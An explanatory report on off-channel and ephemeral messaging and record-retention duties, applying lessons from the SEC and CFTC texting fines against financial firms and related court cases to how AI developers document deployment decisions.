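# Off-channel messaging and record retention for AI deployment decisions

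## What a decision record is and how messages go missing from it

A decision record is the evidence an organisation keeps of who decided what, when, on what information and over which objections. At a company that develops artificial intelligence, the records of greatest interest to the public are those of deployment decisions. These are decisions about whether to release a model, widen access to it, use it for consequential work inside the company, or hold it back. Some of the reasoning goes into formal reports, but people work out the rest in chat threads, text messages and calls. Whether any of that survives depends on the app they used, its settings, and what the law required the company to keep.

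Other industries faced this problem earlier. US regulators have fined Wall Street firms whose staff texted about business outside approved channels, which are messaging systems whose contents the firm saves. A federal judge also sanctioned Google over auto-deleted chats in an antitrust suit brought by the game maker Epic. For AI developers, formal procedures are the easiest place to start because the companies have published a good deal about them.

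### The parts of a deployment decision

A deployment decision usually has six parts: test results, a risk assessment, objections, conditions, an approval, and later changes.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks from its models, describes the official process for deployment decisions fairly completely. Staff run automated tests on each covered model and compile the results into a Capabilities Report. A separate Safeguards Report lists the ways deployment could cause severe harm, the protections against each, how well those protections work, and the risk that remains. Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel appointed by the company's leadership. The panel can recommend deployment, ask for more evaluation, or find the safeguards too weak and propose different conditions. The chief executive, or someone they designate, then decides whether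 to deploy and accepts any remaining risk. The board can reverse that decision.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), internal experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months. It covers all the company's public models and some internal ones, so the main document is not tied to a single release. Separate internal reviewers then look for weak methods and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees how the policy is carried out, give final approval. They must send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects members of the board. This process is from version 3.0, dated February. By late May, Anthropic (2026) had reached version 3.3 and had given the trust more say over outside review.

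Including the feedback is useful because it keeps a written record of a reviewer's objections with the report. Objections from people outside the review are not automatically recorded this way, although both companies have procedures for staff to report suspected breaches of the policy.

Procedures like these give each part of the decision an official location. The informal traces are an inference from ordinary office practice, and companies will differ. (A ticket is an entry in the software that teams use to assign and track work.)

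| Part of the decision | Usual formal location | Usual informal traces |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | Evaluation report, test logs | Chat about failed runs, odd scores and whether to run a test again |
| Risk assessment | Risk or safeguards report | Comments on drafts, calls between authors and reviewers |
| Objections | Reviewers' written feedback, a compliance report | Direct messages, texts, a remark in a meeting |
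| Conditions | Approval memo, tickets for the work | A chat in which two people agree that a fix can wait until after launch |
| Approval | Signed memo, minutes, release ticket | A one-word text, a spoken yes on a call |
| Later changes | Change log, new tickets, the next periodic report | Messages among the staff on call during an incident |

The parts of a decision record rarely arrive in a neat order. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had earlier judged only that Astra might reach that level. Further testing changed the assessment, which then required stronger safeguards. Any messages staff exchanged between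 the two judgements about which results to trust and how much protection was enough would belong in the decision record, as the final designation does.

A deployment decision can also concern only internal use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with different safeguards. Anthropic promises that when it puts certain powerful models to internal use between two Risk Reports, the next report will discuss how it made those decisions. By then the decisions may be several months old, and the company can reconstruct them only from what its staff remember and what its systems still hold.

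### Off-channel and ephemeral messages

An off-channel communication is a work message sent through an app, account or device that the organisation does not capture. Ephemeral messaging uses messages that delete themselves after a set time, on any app, approved or not. "Off-channel" describes where a message is and "ephemeral" describes how long it lasts, though people often confuse the two.

An engineer who texts a manager from a personal phone is communicating off-channel, but the text may stay on both phones for ten years. A company's own chat system may erase every message after a day, leaving no record of a conversation between colleagues who used only the approved system. A disappearing message on a private phone is both off-channel and soon deleted.

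The company can still get an old text if it knows to ask and the phone's owner agrees to hand it over. It can switch off a deletion timer on the office system itself within minutes, but it usually cannot recover messages that have already expired.

Lawyers sometimes use "ephemeral" more narrowly. *Commentary on Ephemeral Messaging* (2021), from the Sedona Conference, a US legal research institute, reserves the word for apps that automatically delete messages for both sender and recipient and use end-to-end encryption, which prevents even the app's provider from reading the text. An ordinary office chat tool that deletes messages after a day would often fall outside that definition. Encryption hardly matters to someone trying to reconstruct a decision, so the broader meaning is more useful.

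The Sedona Conference also describes a middle group of "quasi-ephemeral" apps. Some delete messages by default but let a user or an administrator keep chosen ones. Others erase the text but retain the metadata, which records who wrote to whom and when. From metadata, an inspector might learn that a safety lead and a chief executive exchanged forty messages on the night before a release, but not what they wrote. Even with the strictest apps, a participant can photograph the screen with a second phone, but those photographs preserve only the messages that the participant chose to keep.

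### Four ways evidence goes missing

Sometimes a record is missing because nobody wrote anything down. For example, a chief executive asks on a call whether anyone is uncomfortable with the launch date, one person says yes, and the group talks it through. No messaging policy can recover that exchange, which would survive only if someone had thought to write a note.

Evidence also goes missing when people write it where the company does not capture it. The message exists, perhaps for years, but a search of company systems will not find it, and the company can say in good faith that it has searched everything it holds. The evidence then depends on one person's phone, and the company can lose it when that person leaves or replaces the handset.

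A third kind of loss comes from timers that delete messages on schedule regardless of content, so a warning about a failed test disappears along with a lunch plan. Often nobody decided to delete that particular work conversation, because an administrator had set a default long before or one participant had turned on disappearing messages before the chat turned to work. On Signal, an encrypted messaging app, the setting applies to everyone in the conversation, and the timer starts for each recipient when that person reads the message.

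The remaining kind is easy to overlook because the company kept the evidence but cannot find it or tie it to the decision. A message that reads "fine, ship it" is of little use if nobody can tell which version of which model it refers to. Code names change, and a link in an old thread may lead to a test dashboard that now displays newer numbers. The Sedona Conference observes that the value of old data is hard to judge later, and that sorting it may take laborious review long after everyone has forgotten why it exists. Its commentary gives this as a reason to delete routine material early, but it is at least as good a reason to label important material on the day it is created.

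As one measure for a future in which AI can automate much of AI research, Anthropic intends to collect logs of "all critical AI-development activities" in one place and have AI analyse them for security threats and worrying behaviour. These logs should make test results and later changes much easier to trace. Going by the policy's wording, though, they probably would not include texts between two executives about a launch date.

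Each kind of loss needs its own remedy, and a company can fix one without fixing the others. For example, a firm that forbids business on personal phones keeps messages out of private archives, but if its office chat deletes messages after one day, the firm has no lasting archive of its own.

### Duties to create, retain and preserve

Whether a company has done anything wrong when a message disappears depends on which duty it was under at the time. A duty to create a record begins when the company makes the decision, and requires someone to write down the reasons. A duty to retain begins once a record exists and runs for a fixed period, whether or not anyone complains. A duty to preserve begins only when a lawsuit or investigation is reasonably expected.

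AI developers' commitments on records are mostly commitments to create them. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises to document the reports that reach its advisory group, along with the group's "decision and reasoning". The same framework allows leadership to decide without the group, and this promise would not cover such a decision. OpenAI (2026) partly fills this gap in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May to explain how its practices fit California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice. There it commits to documenting why a model's risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might stop holding. In September the company went further and argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run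 that uses reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward.

All of these produce a document, but a company could honour every one by writing a careful justification and still lose the message thread in which a colleague disputed it.

A duty to retain, or retention rule, would require keeping the thread, provided the rule covers messages. The US rules behind the Wall Street fines are of this type.

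The duty to preserve evidence is the one that applies to companies in general. In the United States it comes from common law, which judges have built up case by case. Once a dispute is reasonably foreseeable, the company must issue a litigation hold, which instructs the people who have relevant material (lawyers call them custodians) to stop deleting it. The hold must also cover disappearing messages and auto-delete settings, as the law firm Reed Smith stresses in *The hidden litigation risk of disappearing messages*. Losing evidence in breach of the duty is called spoliation.

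Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs what a federal court can do about lost electronic evidence. The court can act only if the party should have preserved the material for litigation, the party failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and other sources cannot replace what was lost. If the loss has harmed the other side's case, the court may order measures no greater than necessary to cure that harm. The court may also impose severe penalties, which are to draw an adverse inference (assume that the lost material was unfavourable) or to decide the whole case against the party that lost it. These penalties require a finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence, and gross negligence does not meet that standard.

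Rule 37(e) applies only if the duty to preserve began before the material was lost, according to the drafting committee's notes, which the e-Discovery Team's *Rule 37(e)* reproduces. The rule itself does not create that duty, as the Federal Judicial Center's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2015) makes clear.

Suppose a developer's chat system deletes messages after 30 days. On 10 February, a tester writes that the biology evaluation ran on an outdated version of the model, and a manager replies that the new version is close enough. On 1 March, the chief executive approves the release with a memo recording that the model passed. Both messages are deleted on 12 March, but the memo survives. On 20 June, a lawyer's letter arrives about harm involving the model, and the company suspends automatic deletion the same day. If nobody had reason to expect a dispute before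 the letter, and no statute, contract or order required the company to keep the messages, it has broken no duty.

The U.S. Supreme Court has accepted the practice of destroying business records under a retention policy. *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005) concerned Enron's auditor, which told its staff to destroy documents under its retention policy as Enron's financial troubles became public in 2001. The Court overturned the firm's conviction because the jury instructions had not required enough awareness of wrongdoing. Mondaq's *The Supreme Court's Decision in Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* quotes the justices' remark that such policies are "common in business" and exist partly "to keep certain information from getting into the hands of others". Telling staff to follow a valid policy is not wrongful in ordinary circumstances, but a separate federal statute from 2002 makes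 it a crime to destroy records in order to obstruct a federal investigation, even one that has not yet begun.

It is uncertain when a dispute becomes foreseeable. The committee told courts to ask how far a party was on notice that litigation was likely and that the information would matter, and warned them against hindsight. A specific complaint from an injured user probably gives a developer that notice, but general knowledge that a powerful model could hurt somebody probably does not. A good deal of time can pass before such a complaint arrives, and messages on a deletion timer can disappear in the meantime.

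A retention rule would remove the need to guess, but it could not rely on Rule 37(e) for enforcement. The committee cautioned that breaking some other record-keeping obligation does not by itself prove that a party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve information for a particular lawsuit. A regulator that wants deployment messages kept would therefore need its own penalty.

### What a later reader would be missing

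The people who may need the record include directors reviewing a release that went badly, judges, government inspectors and, more recently, embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators with continuing access inside a developer. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four such organisations in November 2026. From the formal documents alone, any of these people could probably establish the test scores, the stated level of risk and the name on the approval. They would find it much harder to learn whether the person who approved the release had heard the strongest objection to it, or whether a condition disappeared because the work was finished or because the launch date had come. For each case, the question is what a later board, court or inspector could not reconstruct if the informal part of the record were gone.

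## The fines on Wall Street firms for texting outside approved channels

Between December 2021 and January 2025, two US regulators fined more than a hundred financial firms a total of at least $3 billion because their staff had discussed business in messages that the firms did not save. The regulators were the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees markets in shares and bonds, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, swaps and other derivatives. A financial firm breaks the law simply by failing to keep a message that retention rules cover, so neither agency had to show that anyone had cheated a customer or that a firm had expected a lawsuit.

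### The retention rules

The broadest rule, Rule 17a-4(b)(4) under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, applies to broker-dealers, which trade securities for customers or for themselves. Its current text is in *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. A broker-dealer must keep all communications it receives, and copies of all those it sends, "relating to its business as such", including messages between colleagues. It must keep them for at least three years and make them easily accessible for the first two. Critics say the rule covers far too many messages, and amendments are pending.

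The rule also requires an electronic storage system either to log every change and deletion with its date and time, or to hold the records in a form that nobody can overwrite or erase. The firm must be able to hand over a record immediately when an examiner asks. An ordinary messaging app on a trader's own phone does not meet these conditions. The firm is in breach even if the trader keeps a text for ten years, because the duty to keep it belongs to the firm.

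Investment advisers, which manage money or recommend investments for clients, must keep fewer kinds of messages than broker-dealers, but for longer. Rule 204-2(a)(7) under the Investment Advisers Act covers written communications about advice, movements of money or securities, orders to trade, and investment performance. The eCFR's *Books and records to be maintained by investment advisers* gives the period as five years from the end of the fiscal year in which the firm made the last entry. If an adviser whose fiscal year ends in December texted a client on 15 March 2023 to recommend a bond, it must keep that text until the end of 2028, whereas a broker-dealer could delete the same text in March 2026. The adviser's list does not include a text to its landlord about the office lease, but a broker-dealer would have to decide whether the lease relates to its "business as such".

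The CFTC has its own rules for the firms it registers, which include futures brokers and swap dealers. A 2012 CFTC rule, since amended, required futures brokers and several other kinds of firm to keep written communications that lead to a trade, such as quotes, bids and instructions. It named instant messages, chat rooms and mobile devices, so firms had plenty of notice that a text could be a record. The eCFR's *Regulatory records; retention and production* usually requires firms to keep a record for five years after it is created. Firms must keep most swap records until the swap ends and for five years after that. They must keep any required records of oral communications for only one year.

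A broker-dealer whose chat system deleted a business message after 30 days would be in breach that day, even with no dispute in sight.

### JPMorgan and the messages from a third party

The first of the large fines grew out of a CFTC investigation into some of JPMorgan's trading, in which staff had subpoenaed the bank's communications. According to the CFTC (2021), messages obtained from a third party showed that JPMorgan traders had been using personal texts and WhatsApp, and some of those messages fell within the subpoenas. When the staff raised this with the bank, it told them it knew that its employees' use of unapproved methods was widespread and longstanding.

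If everyone in those chats had worked for JPMorgan, no third party would have had a copy to hand over. AI deployment decisions are mostly made in conversations between colleagues, so an outsider is less likely to reveal a missing thread by accident.

On 17 December 2021, JPMorgan settled with the SEC for $125 million and with the CFTC for $75 million. The CFTC's order covers the bank's commodities and swaps businesses and goes back to at least July 2015. The SEC's order covers its securities broker-dealer between January 2018 and November 2020. According to the SEC's *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures* (2021), the firm admitted that employees had often discussed securities business by text, WhatsApp and personal email, and that it had preserved none of those messages.

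Both agencies described the scale only roughly. The SEC called the failures firm-wide, and the CFTC found that JPMorgan had failed to keep "thousands" of business messages in the areas the agency regulates. Messages that the firm never captured would be hard to count precisely.

JPMorgan had a policy against this, but the people responsible for enforcing it, including managing directors and other senior supervisors, also used their own phones for business. The practice was not secret within the firm. An employee who saw a boss texting about a trade would reasonably have concluded that the firm did not take its written policy seriously. Both agencies therefore charged JPMorgan with failing to supervise its staff as well as with losing records.

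During this period, the SEC sent JPMorgan subpoenas and voluntary requests in many other matters, and the firm often replied without searching its employees' personal devices. JPMorgan acknowledged that this had deprived SEC staff of evidence for long periods, and in some cases permanently. An SEC official said the failures had hindered several investigations and forced the staff to take extra steps. Anyone who relied on JPMorgan's answers at the time had no way of knowing that messages were missing.

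### The sweep from 2022 to 2025

By then the SEC was already looking at other firms. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *16 “At One Blow”* (2022) dates the start of the sweep to September 2021. When the SEC announced the JPMorgan settlement that December, it said the findings had led it to open further investigations, and it gave an email address for firms that wanted to report themselves.

The first group settlement came on 27 September 2022, when the SEC (2022) charged 15 broker-dealers and one affiliated investment adviser. Eight banking groups, including Goldman Sachs, Citigroup and Morgan Stanley, agreed to pay $125 million each. Jefferies and Nomura agreed to pay $50 million each, and Cantor Fitzgerald $10 million.

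The SEC relied on messages that each firm gathered from the personal devices of a sample of its staff, including senior and junior investment bankers and debt and equity traders. The messages showed that employees routinely texted about business from January 2018 to September 2021, and that the firms kept only a small part of those texts. Supervisors and senior executives at all 16 firms were among those texting.

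A sample like this is good evidence that a practice was common, but much weaker evidence of how many messages a firm lost. It probably also misses some of the most interesting messages, because it can include only texts that are still on the phones when the firm collects them. If two bankers had set their messages to disappear, their conversation would most likely have been gone before anyone looked.

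On the same day, the CFTC (2022) announced settlements with affiliates of 11 financial institutions, again over texts, WhatsApp and Signal. In several cases it had discovered the practice while investigating trading, as it had at JPMorgan. After a review, each institution acknowledged that it had been aware of widespread and longstanding use of unapproved methods. The CFTC found that each had failed to keep "hundreds if not thousands" of business messages.

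In the SEC cases, the firms admitted the facts in the orders and acknowledged that their conduct had broken the record-keeping rules. The firms also made admissions in the CFTC settlements, except that Bank of America and Nomura neither admitted nor denied certain findings.

In the next round, in August 2023, the SEC (2023) announced $289 million in penalties against 11 firms, including $125 million against Wells Fargo's businesses. Seven weeks later, the SEC (2023) announced another $79 million in penalties against ten more firms, some of them investment advisers. The firms' admissions reflect the difference between the two SEC rules. The broker-dealers admitted to texts about their business in general, while the advisers admitted to messages about recommendations and advice.

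In August 2024 the sweep extended further beyond the big investment banks. The SEC's *Twenty-Six Firms to Pay More Than $390 Million Combined* (2024) lists penalties ranging from $50 million each for Ameriprise, Edward Jones, LPL and Raymond James to $400,000 for the US arm of Haitong, a Chinese securities firm. The agency also brought its first off-channel messaging cases against municipal advisors, which advise local governments on borrowing.

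The SEC's *Twelve Firms to Pay More Than $63 Million Combined* followed in January 2025 and dealt mainly with investment advisers. PLANADVISER, a trade publication, lists penalties of $11 million for KKR and $8.5 million each for Apollo, Carlyle and TPG. The law firm White & Case titled its note *SEC Announces Possible Last Wave of Off-Channel Communications Enforcement Actions*.

### Adding up the penalties

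News reports and law firms give different totals for these fines, mostly because some include CFTC fines and others don't, and because the totals have different end dates. In November 2024, the SEC (2024) reported that it had fined more than 100 firms a total of more than $2 billion since December 2021. That total excludes CFTC fines and the January 2025 settlements, which came later.

The table totals the main rounds of fines. An SEC fiscal year runs from October to September, so the row for fiscal 2024 already includes the 26 firms and $392.75 million in fines from August 2024.

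| Round | Firms charged by the SEC | SEC penalties | CFTC penalties counted here |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 (JPMorgan) | 1 | $125 million | $75 million |
| September 2022 | 16 | $1.11 billion | $711 million |
| August 2023 | 11 | $289 million | – |
| September 2023 | 10 | $79 million | – |
| Fiscal 2024 | More than 70 | More than $600 million | – |
| January 2025 | 12 | $63.1 million | – |
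| Sum | More than 120 | More than $2.26 billion | $786 million |

The combined sum is a little over $3 billion, but the true figure is higher because the table omits the CFTC's settlements with Wells Fargo, BNP Paribas, Société Générale and others in August 2023, with Interactive Brokers that September, and with Toronto-Dominion, Cowen and Truist in August 2024. The table probably also omits a couple of smaller SEC cases, since the agency counted 30 actions by August 2023 and the first three rounds account for 28.

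The SEC's figure of more than $2 billion, which covers one agency over nearly three years, is easy to confuse with the combined SEC and CFTC total, which had passed $2 billion by the end of September 2022. The combined total includes JPMorgan's $200 million and the $1.8 billion that Shearman & Sterling's *SEC And CFTC Orders Concerning Electronic Communications* gives for both agencies' settlements that month.

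The 16 firms the SEC fined in September 2022 and the 11 institutions the CFTC fined belong largely to the same banking groups, so adding the two figures would count the same banks twice. The SEC also counted some affiliates separately.

### Consultants and credit for self-reporting

Besides paying fines, firms in the earlier rounds agreed to hire compliance consultants to review how they retained electronic messages found on personal devices and how they dealt with employees who broke their messaging policies. The second review was at least as important as the first, because every firm in the CFTC's 2022 cases already had a policy that generally prohibited business on unapproved apps. At each firm, some of the supervisors responsible for enforcing that policy had ignored it.

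Firms that reported their own violations paid smaller penalties. In September 2023, Perella Weinberg, an investment bank that had reported itself, paid $2.5 million together with two affiliates, while the other penalties in that round ranged from $8 million to $35 million. In August 2024, Truist paid $5.5 million, Cetera $4.5 million and Hilltop $1.6 million. The SEC said all three would have paid significantly more if they had not reported themselves.

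Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *SEC Off-Channel Communications Enforcement Sweep Continues* (2025) reports that one firm in the January 2025 round paid $600,000 after reporting itself, while penalties generally ranged from $4 million to $12 million. That firm was PJT Partners, an investment bank. Another firm avoided a penalty, which Seward & Kissel (2024) attribute to its reporting the problem, fixing it promptly and giving the SEC's staff substantial help.

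The value of the credit for self-reporting is hard to estimate because the firms differed in size and in how badly they had failed. The smallest penalty in the August 2024 round, $400,000, went to Haitong, which had not self-reported. Still, the discounts gave firms a reason to look for violations they might otherwise have preferred not to find. But a firm that searches its employees' phones will probably find some, and it then has to decide whether to tell the regulator before being asked.

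### Whether staff changed their habits

There is little evidence on whether the fines changed firms' behavior. According to the settlement announcements, firms had begun to improve their policies, but this is weak evidence because the old policies already prohibited the conduct. Grewal said in August 2023 that some firms had heeded the message but many still had not. By November 2024 the SEC was reporting that more firms were coming forward and fixing problems. This is encouraging, but the SEC was describing the results of its own campaign, and the firms that reported themselves had still had the problem.

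The conduct in the 2023 cases went back to at least 2019, so much of it took place before JPMorgan paid its fine. The long run of cases therefore does not prove that firms ignored the early fines. The later rounds came partly because the SEC needed time to work through an industry in which nearly everyone had been doing the same thing.

Repeat findings might be a better guide. None of the banking groups in the September 2022 settlement appears again in the SEC's lists for August 2023, September 2023 or August 2024. Their staff may have moved to approved apps, or the SEC may have spent those years on firms it had not yet examined and not gone back to check. A second sample of phones from the same firms, collected in the same way, would help show which explanation is right, but there is no mention of one in the SEC's enforcement summary for 2024.

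The SEC fined JPMorgan again in June 2023, this time $4 million for deleting about 47 million electronic communications from some 8,700 mailboxes, according to NYU's *J.P. Morgan Securities LLC*, an entry in a database of enforcement cases. The messages dated from the first four months of 2018, and many were business records that the firm had to keep. During those months, JPMorgan's staff were also texting outside the approved channels, so the firm failed to keep those texts and later erased a large part of what staff had written in the approved channels. Moving everyone onto an approved app would have fixed the first problem but not the deletions.

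Fines on firms also show little about what happened to individual employees. The SEC's group settlements were with companies. In a smaller case in September 2022, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's own regulator, also acted against individuals. They were two executives of a broker-dealer, including its president, according to an article on JD Supra, which publishes law firms' commentary. At least 24 of the firm's employees had texted about business on personal devices, and the firm agreed to a $1.5 million fine.

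### Lost messages and underlying misconduct

Most of these cases alleged only poor record-keeping and supervision. The SEC did not claim that the bankers had used the texts to rig prices or mislead clients. Its chair at the time, Gary Gensler, pointed out that traders had used unofficial channels for wrongdoing in the 2013 foreign exchange scandal. That is a good reason for the rule, but it is not evidence of wrongdoing at the firms in the sweep. At JPMorgan, staff texted openly and their managers joined in, so convenience probably explains most of the texting better than concealment does.

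The CFTC has treated deliberate deletion differently. In February 2021 it sued a trader named Gorman, accusing him of making false or misleading statements to its staff about deleting messages from a personal device. According to the CFTC's summary of the complaint, its enforcement division had already asked for those messages to be preserved. The case concerned one person's alleged dishonesty during an investigation, which a regulator could pursue without any general rule on keeping texts.

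The agencies had firmer evidence of harm to investigations in some cases than in others. JPMorgan acknowledged the harm, and the firm in the FINRA case had kept that regulator from fully investigating two matters. For the 16 firms of September 2022, the SEC said only that they had "likely" deprived it of messages in various investigations. In both of the 2023 rounds, it said the same of "certain of the firms". Regulators can seldom prove that a lost message would have mattered without finding a copy of it. The CFTC got some of JPMorgan's messages from a third party, but nobody can say whether the messages JPMorgan permanently lost would have changed the outcome of an investigation.

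## The dispute over which messages a firm must keep

Rule 17a-4 requires a broker-dealer to keep messages "relating to its business as such", and firms have long complained that the limits of that phrase are unclear. It has been in the rule since 1961 without a definition, according to *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking*, a note by the law firm Sidley on the agency's 2026 plans. The nearest thing to guidance is a remark in a 2001 SEC release that a message's content and audience determine whether a firm must keep it, regardless of whether it is on paper or electronic. Under that test a text message can clearly be a record, but the test is much less help in deciding whether a firm must keep a text in which two traders complain that the pricing software is giving odd numbers.

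The complaint is older than the texting cases. The Investment Company Institute, a trade group for investment funds, said in a comment on an earlier set of SEC amendments that the phrase needed clarifying. It wanted each broker-dealer to write a retention policy suited to its own business.

A retention rule for AI developers would also have to specify which messages they must keep. If a law covered messages "relating to a deployment decision", someone would have to judge whether a remark about a slow test run counts, and do so before anyone knew whether the release had gone badly.

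### The Qatalyst dissent

In September 2024, the SEC settled with Qatalyst Partners, an investment bank whose staff had texted about business. Radical Compliance's *Another Take on Messaging Apps* describes the firm's long effort to prevent this. It had policies against off-channel messages as far back as 2008, trained its staff at least once a year, and told them to leave personal phone numbers out of their email signatures. In 2017 it gave them a texting service that saved messages. In 2020 it required everyone to do business on firm-issued devices, and it later extended its policies to Slack and LinkedIn. Staff had to attest each year that they had complied, and the firm disciplined some who had not.

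The SEC still found a violation, because Qatalyst had not monitored its staff enough to ensure they "always" followed its policies. The order does not explain what more Qatalyst should have done, as the law firm Morgan Lewis complained in *The SEC's Recent Off-Channel Communications Settlements Create More Uncertainty* (2024). Qatalyst paid no penalty. The SEC's enforcement director, Gurbir Grewal, credited it with reporting itself and fixing the problem, even though senior leaders had taken part and the texting had continued after the first fines in 2021.

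Two of the five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, dissented. They objected above all to the word "always". They argued that if procedures are reasonable only when everyone follows them all the time, then reasonable means perfect, and no firm will manage that. A firm that keeps looking will keep finding stray texts, and the SEC can penalize it again every few years. They concluded that firms did not seem to have "an achievable path to compliance".

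Peirce and Uyeda had voted for many of the early cases, though with what they called deep reservations. They now wanted the SEC to rewrite the rules instead. People now text much of what they would once have said aloud, and the rules never required firms to keep office talk, so they asked whether the SEC should exempt "the modern-day equivalent of oral chatter". They also pointed out that some clients prefer unapproved apps, and that checking employees' own phones can intrude on their privacy and may raise employment law questions.

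Peirce was blunter at a congressional hearing that day, calling the sweep a "cash cow" for the agency, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Texting Crackdown a 'Cash Cow' for the SEC* (2024). She said the typical case involved no fraud and no problem other than record-keeping, though she called that a serious problem in itself.

Paul Atkins, who became the SEC's chair in 2025, has made much the same argument. In October 2025 he said that some record-keeping cases had used resources "not commensurate with any measure of investor harm", as ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Chief Texting Crackdown Went Too Far* (2025) reports.

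The dissent is persuasive about Qatalyst, but much less so about a firm like JPMorgan, whose managers openly ignored their own policy. Critics can also cite the SEC's loss of text messages belonging to Gary Gensler, the chair who oversaw most of the sweep. This example helps them less than it seems, because the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Avoidable Errors Led to the Loss of Former SEC Chair Gary Gensler's Text Messages* (2025) attributes the loss to mistakes the agency could have prevented.

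### What the industry proposed

The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), the main US trade group for broker-dealers, investment banks and asset managers, turned these complaints into draft replacement wording for the rules. The draft is attached to its letter to Atkins of 15 October, *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules* (2025).

In its letter, SIFMA proposes dropping "business as such" as the test for broker-dealers. Firms would instead keep written messages that relate "substantively" to underwriting, buying or selling securities, or to certain swaps. SIFMA describes this as a duty to keep "client-facing" communications and says it would restore the original purpose of the rules. The current rule expressly covers "inter-office memoranda and communications", which is hard to reconcile with a purpose limited to clients.

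SIFMA's draft is broader than its summary. It would still cover broker-dealers' internal messages "to multiple natural persons" who must register with the industry's self-regulator, as brokers and traders generally must. It would also cover messages among investment advisers' staff about advice, orders, client money or performance. The literal broker-dealer wording leaves out a message from one trader to one colleague, although SIFMA may not have intended that. The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *SIFMA Asks the SEC to Significantly Reduce Recordkeeping Obligations* (2025), reads the draft as covering messages among registered staff generally. It expects that limiting the requirement to registered people would dramatically reduce the number of custodians.

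The draft then removes several kinds of material whatever their content:

- transcripts, summaries and recordings of meetings, including those made by AI
- text that people enter in shared tools such as Google Docs, SharePoint and Jira, which is ticketing software
- text in data rooms, where companies post documents for the other side of a deal
- reactions such as likes and emojis
- administrative and logistical messages

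The letter also excludes anything a person types into an AI tool and anything the tool produces, though the draft rules have no separate clause for this. SIFMA reasons that such text does not pass between two people and so is not a communication.

All firms would keep covered messages for three years, down from five for advisers. SIFMA says three years has proved ample for examinations and investigations, but the CFTC's findings against JPMorgan went back more than six years.

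The largest change is a safe harbour, under which a firm would not violate the rule if it had "established and maintained" procedures "reasonably designed" to keep the required messages. Losing a message would not create a presumption that the procedures were poor.

Fund managers want something similar. In May 2026 the ICI and another trade group, the Investment Adviser Association, wrote to the SEC asking for a safe harbour in the advisers' rule. ICI's *SEC Should Adapt Off-Channel Communications Rules for 21st Century* (2026) adds that a rule that makes firms store more messages without dealing with privacy and cyber risks could expose the investors it is meant to protect.

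### The purpose of the rules and the Arete case

The argument for a broad rule starts from the purpose of the records. According to the SEC's *Rule 17a-4 Supporting Statement* (2016), Congress allowed the agency to require whatever records it finds necessary or appropriate in the public interest or to protect investors, and the SEC adopted the first version of Rule 17a-4 in 1939. In the 1990s, the SEC (1998) proposed fuller records in response to state regulators who doubted that the existing ones showed enough about how brokers sold securities. In its August 2024 order against Apex Clearing, a broker-dealer, the SEC repeated that it considers compliance with recordkeeping requirements essential to protecting investors.

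If the records exist so that an examiner can find out whether anyone was harmed, the lack of proven fraud in most of the sweep's cases proves little. An examiner would have looked for fraud in the lost messages, among other places.

Almost every firm in the sweep settled, so for years no court had to decide what "business as such" meant. That changed with *SEC v. Arete Wealth Management*, a case in the federal court for northern Illinois. The SEC accuses former representatives of Arete, a broker-dealer, of recommending shares in an oil and gas offering that turned out to be a fraud, without disclosing their own compensation to investors. They allegedly used texts to conceal the solicitations. Arete asked the court to dismiss the record-keeping charge, arguing that "business as such" was unconstitutionally vague and that the SEC had extended the rule to texts through headline-grabbing settlements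 without giving firms fair notice.

On 27 February 2026 the judge rejected that argument. *Litigated Off-Channel Communications Charge Survives Motion to Dismiss* (Choe and Patrone, 2026) quotes the opinion's remark that it is "difficult to imagine" what the phrase could refer to "except broker-dealer matters". The texts at issue were about soliciting customers, investments, approvals and fundraising. Arete had also cited the Qatalyst dissent, but the judge replied that the dissenters wanted the rules modernised, and that for now "the rules say what they say". It also did not help Arete that the whole industry had been doing the same thing, since being common does not excuse misconduct.

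The judge let two record-keeping claims proceed, one against the firm for failing to keep the messages and one against two former representatives for aiding and abetting that failure. The second claim survived because the representatives allegedly knew the firm banned texting and used texts to avoid its review. The judge inferred from this that they knew nobody would save the messages. The judge dismissed the theory that the representatives had committed securities fraud by using off-channel messages to hide their conduct.

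The decision significantly weakens the vagueness argument, but it leaves much of the boundary unsettled. The judge was deciding only whether the case could go ahead, so no one has yet found that Arete broke the rule, and one trial court's ruling does not bind others. The messages were also an easy case, because soliciting customers is central to a broker's business. The judge did not need to decide whether the rule covers the traders' complaints about their software. Even if the wording is clear enough to satisfy the Constitution, compliance officers may still regularly be unsure which messages to keep.

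### Apex Clearing and the SEC's new agenda

Apex Clearing also went to court, but over the terms of its settlement. It had settled in August 2024 and accepted remedial undertakings that brought it under closer and more expensive supervision by FINRA. The firms that settled in January 2025 got lighter terms without those undertakings. Apex asked the SEC for the same terms, and the agency refused by two votes to one.

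On 25 August 2026 the Fifth Circuit upheld the refusal in *Apex Clearing Corporation v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026). The judges sympathised with Apex and accepted that the January firms had been lucky. But they held that an agency does not have to settle with everyone on equal terms, and that a better deal for another firm was not a change of circumstances that required the SEC to reopen Apex's settlement. The court did not address how far "business as such" extends.

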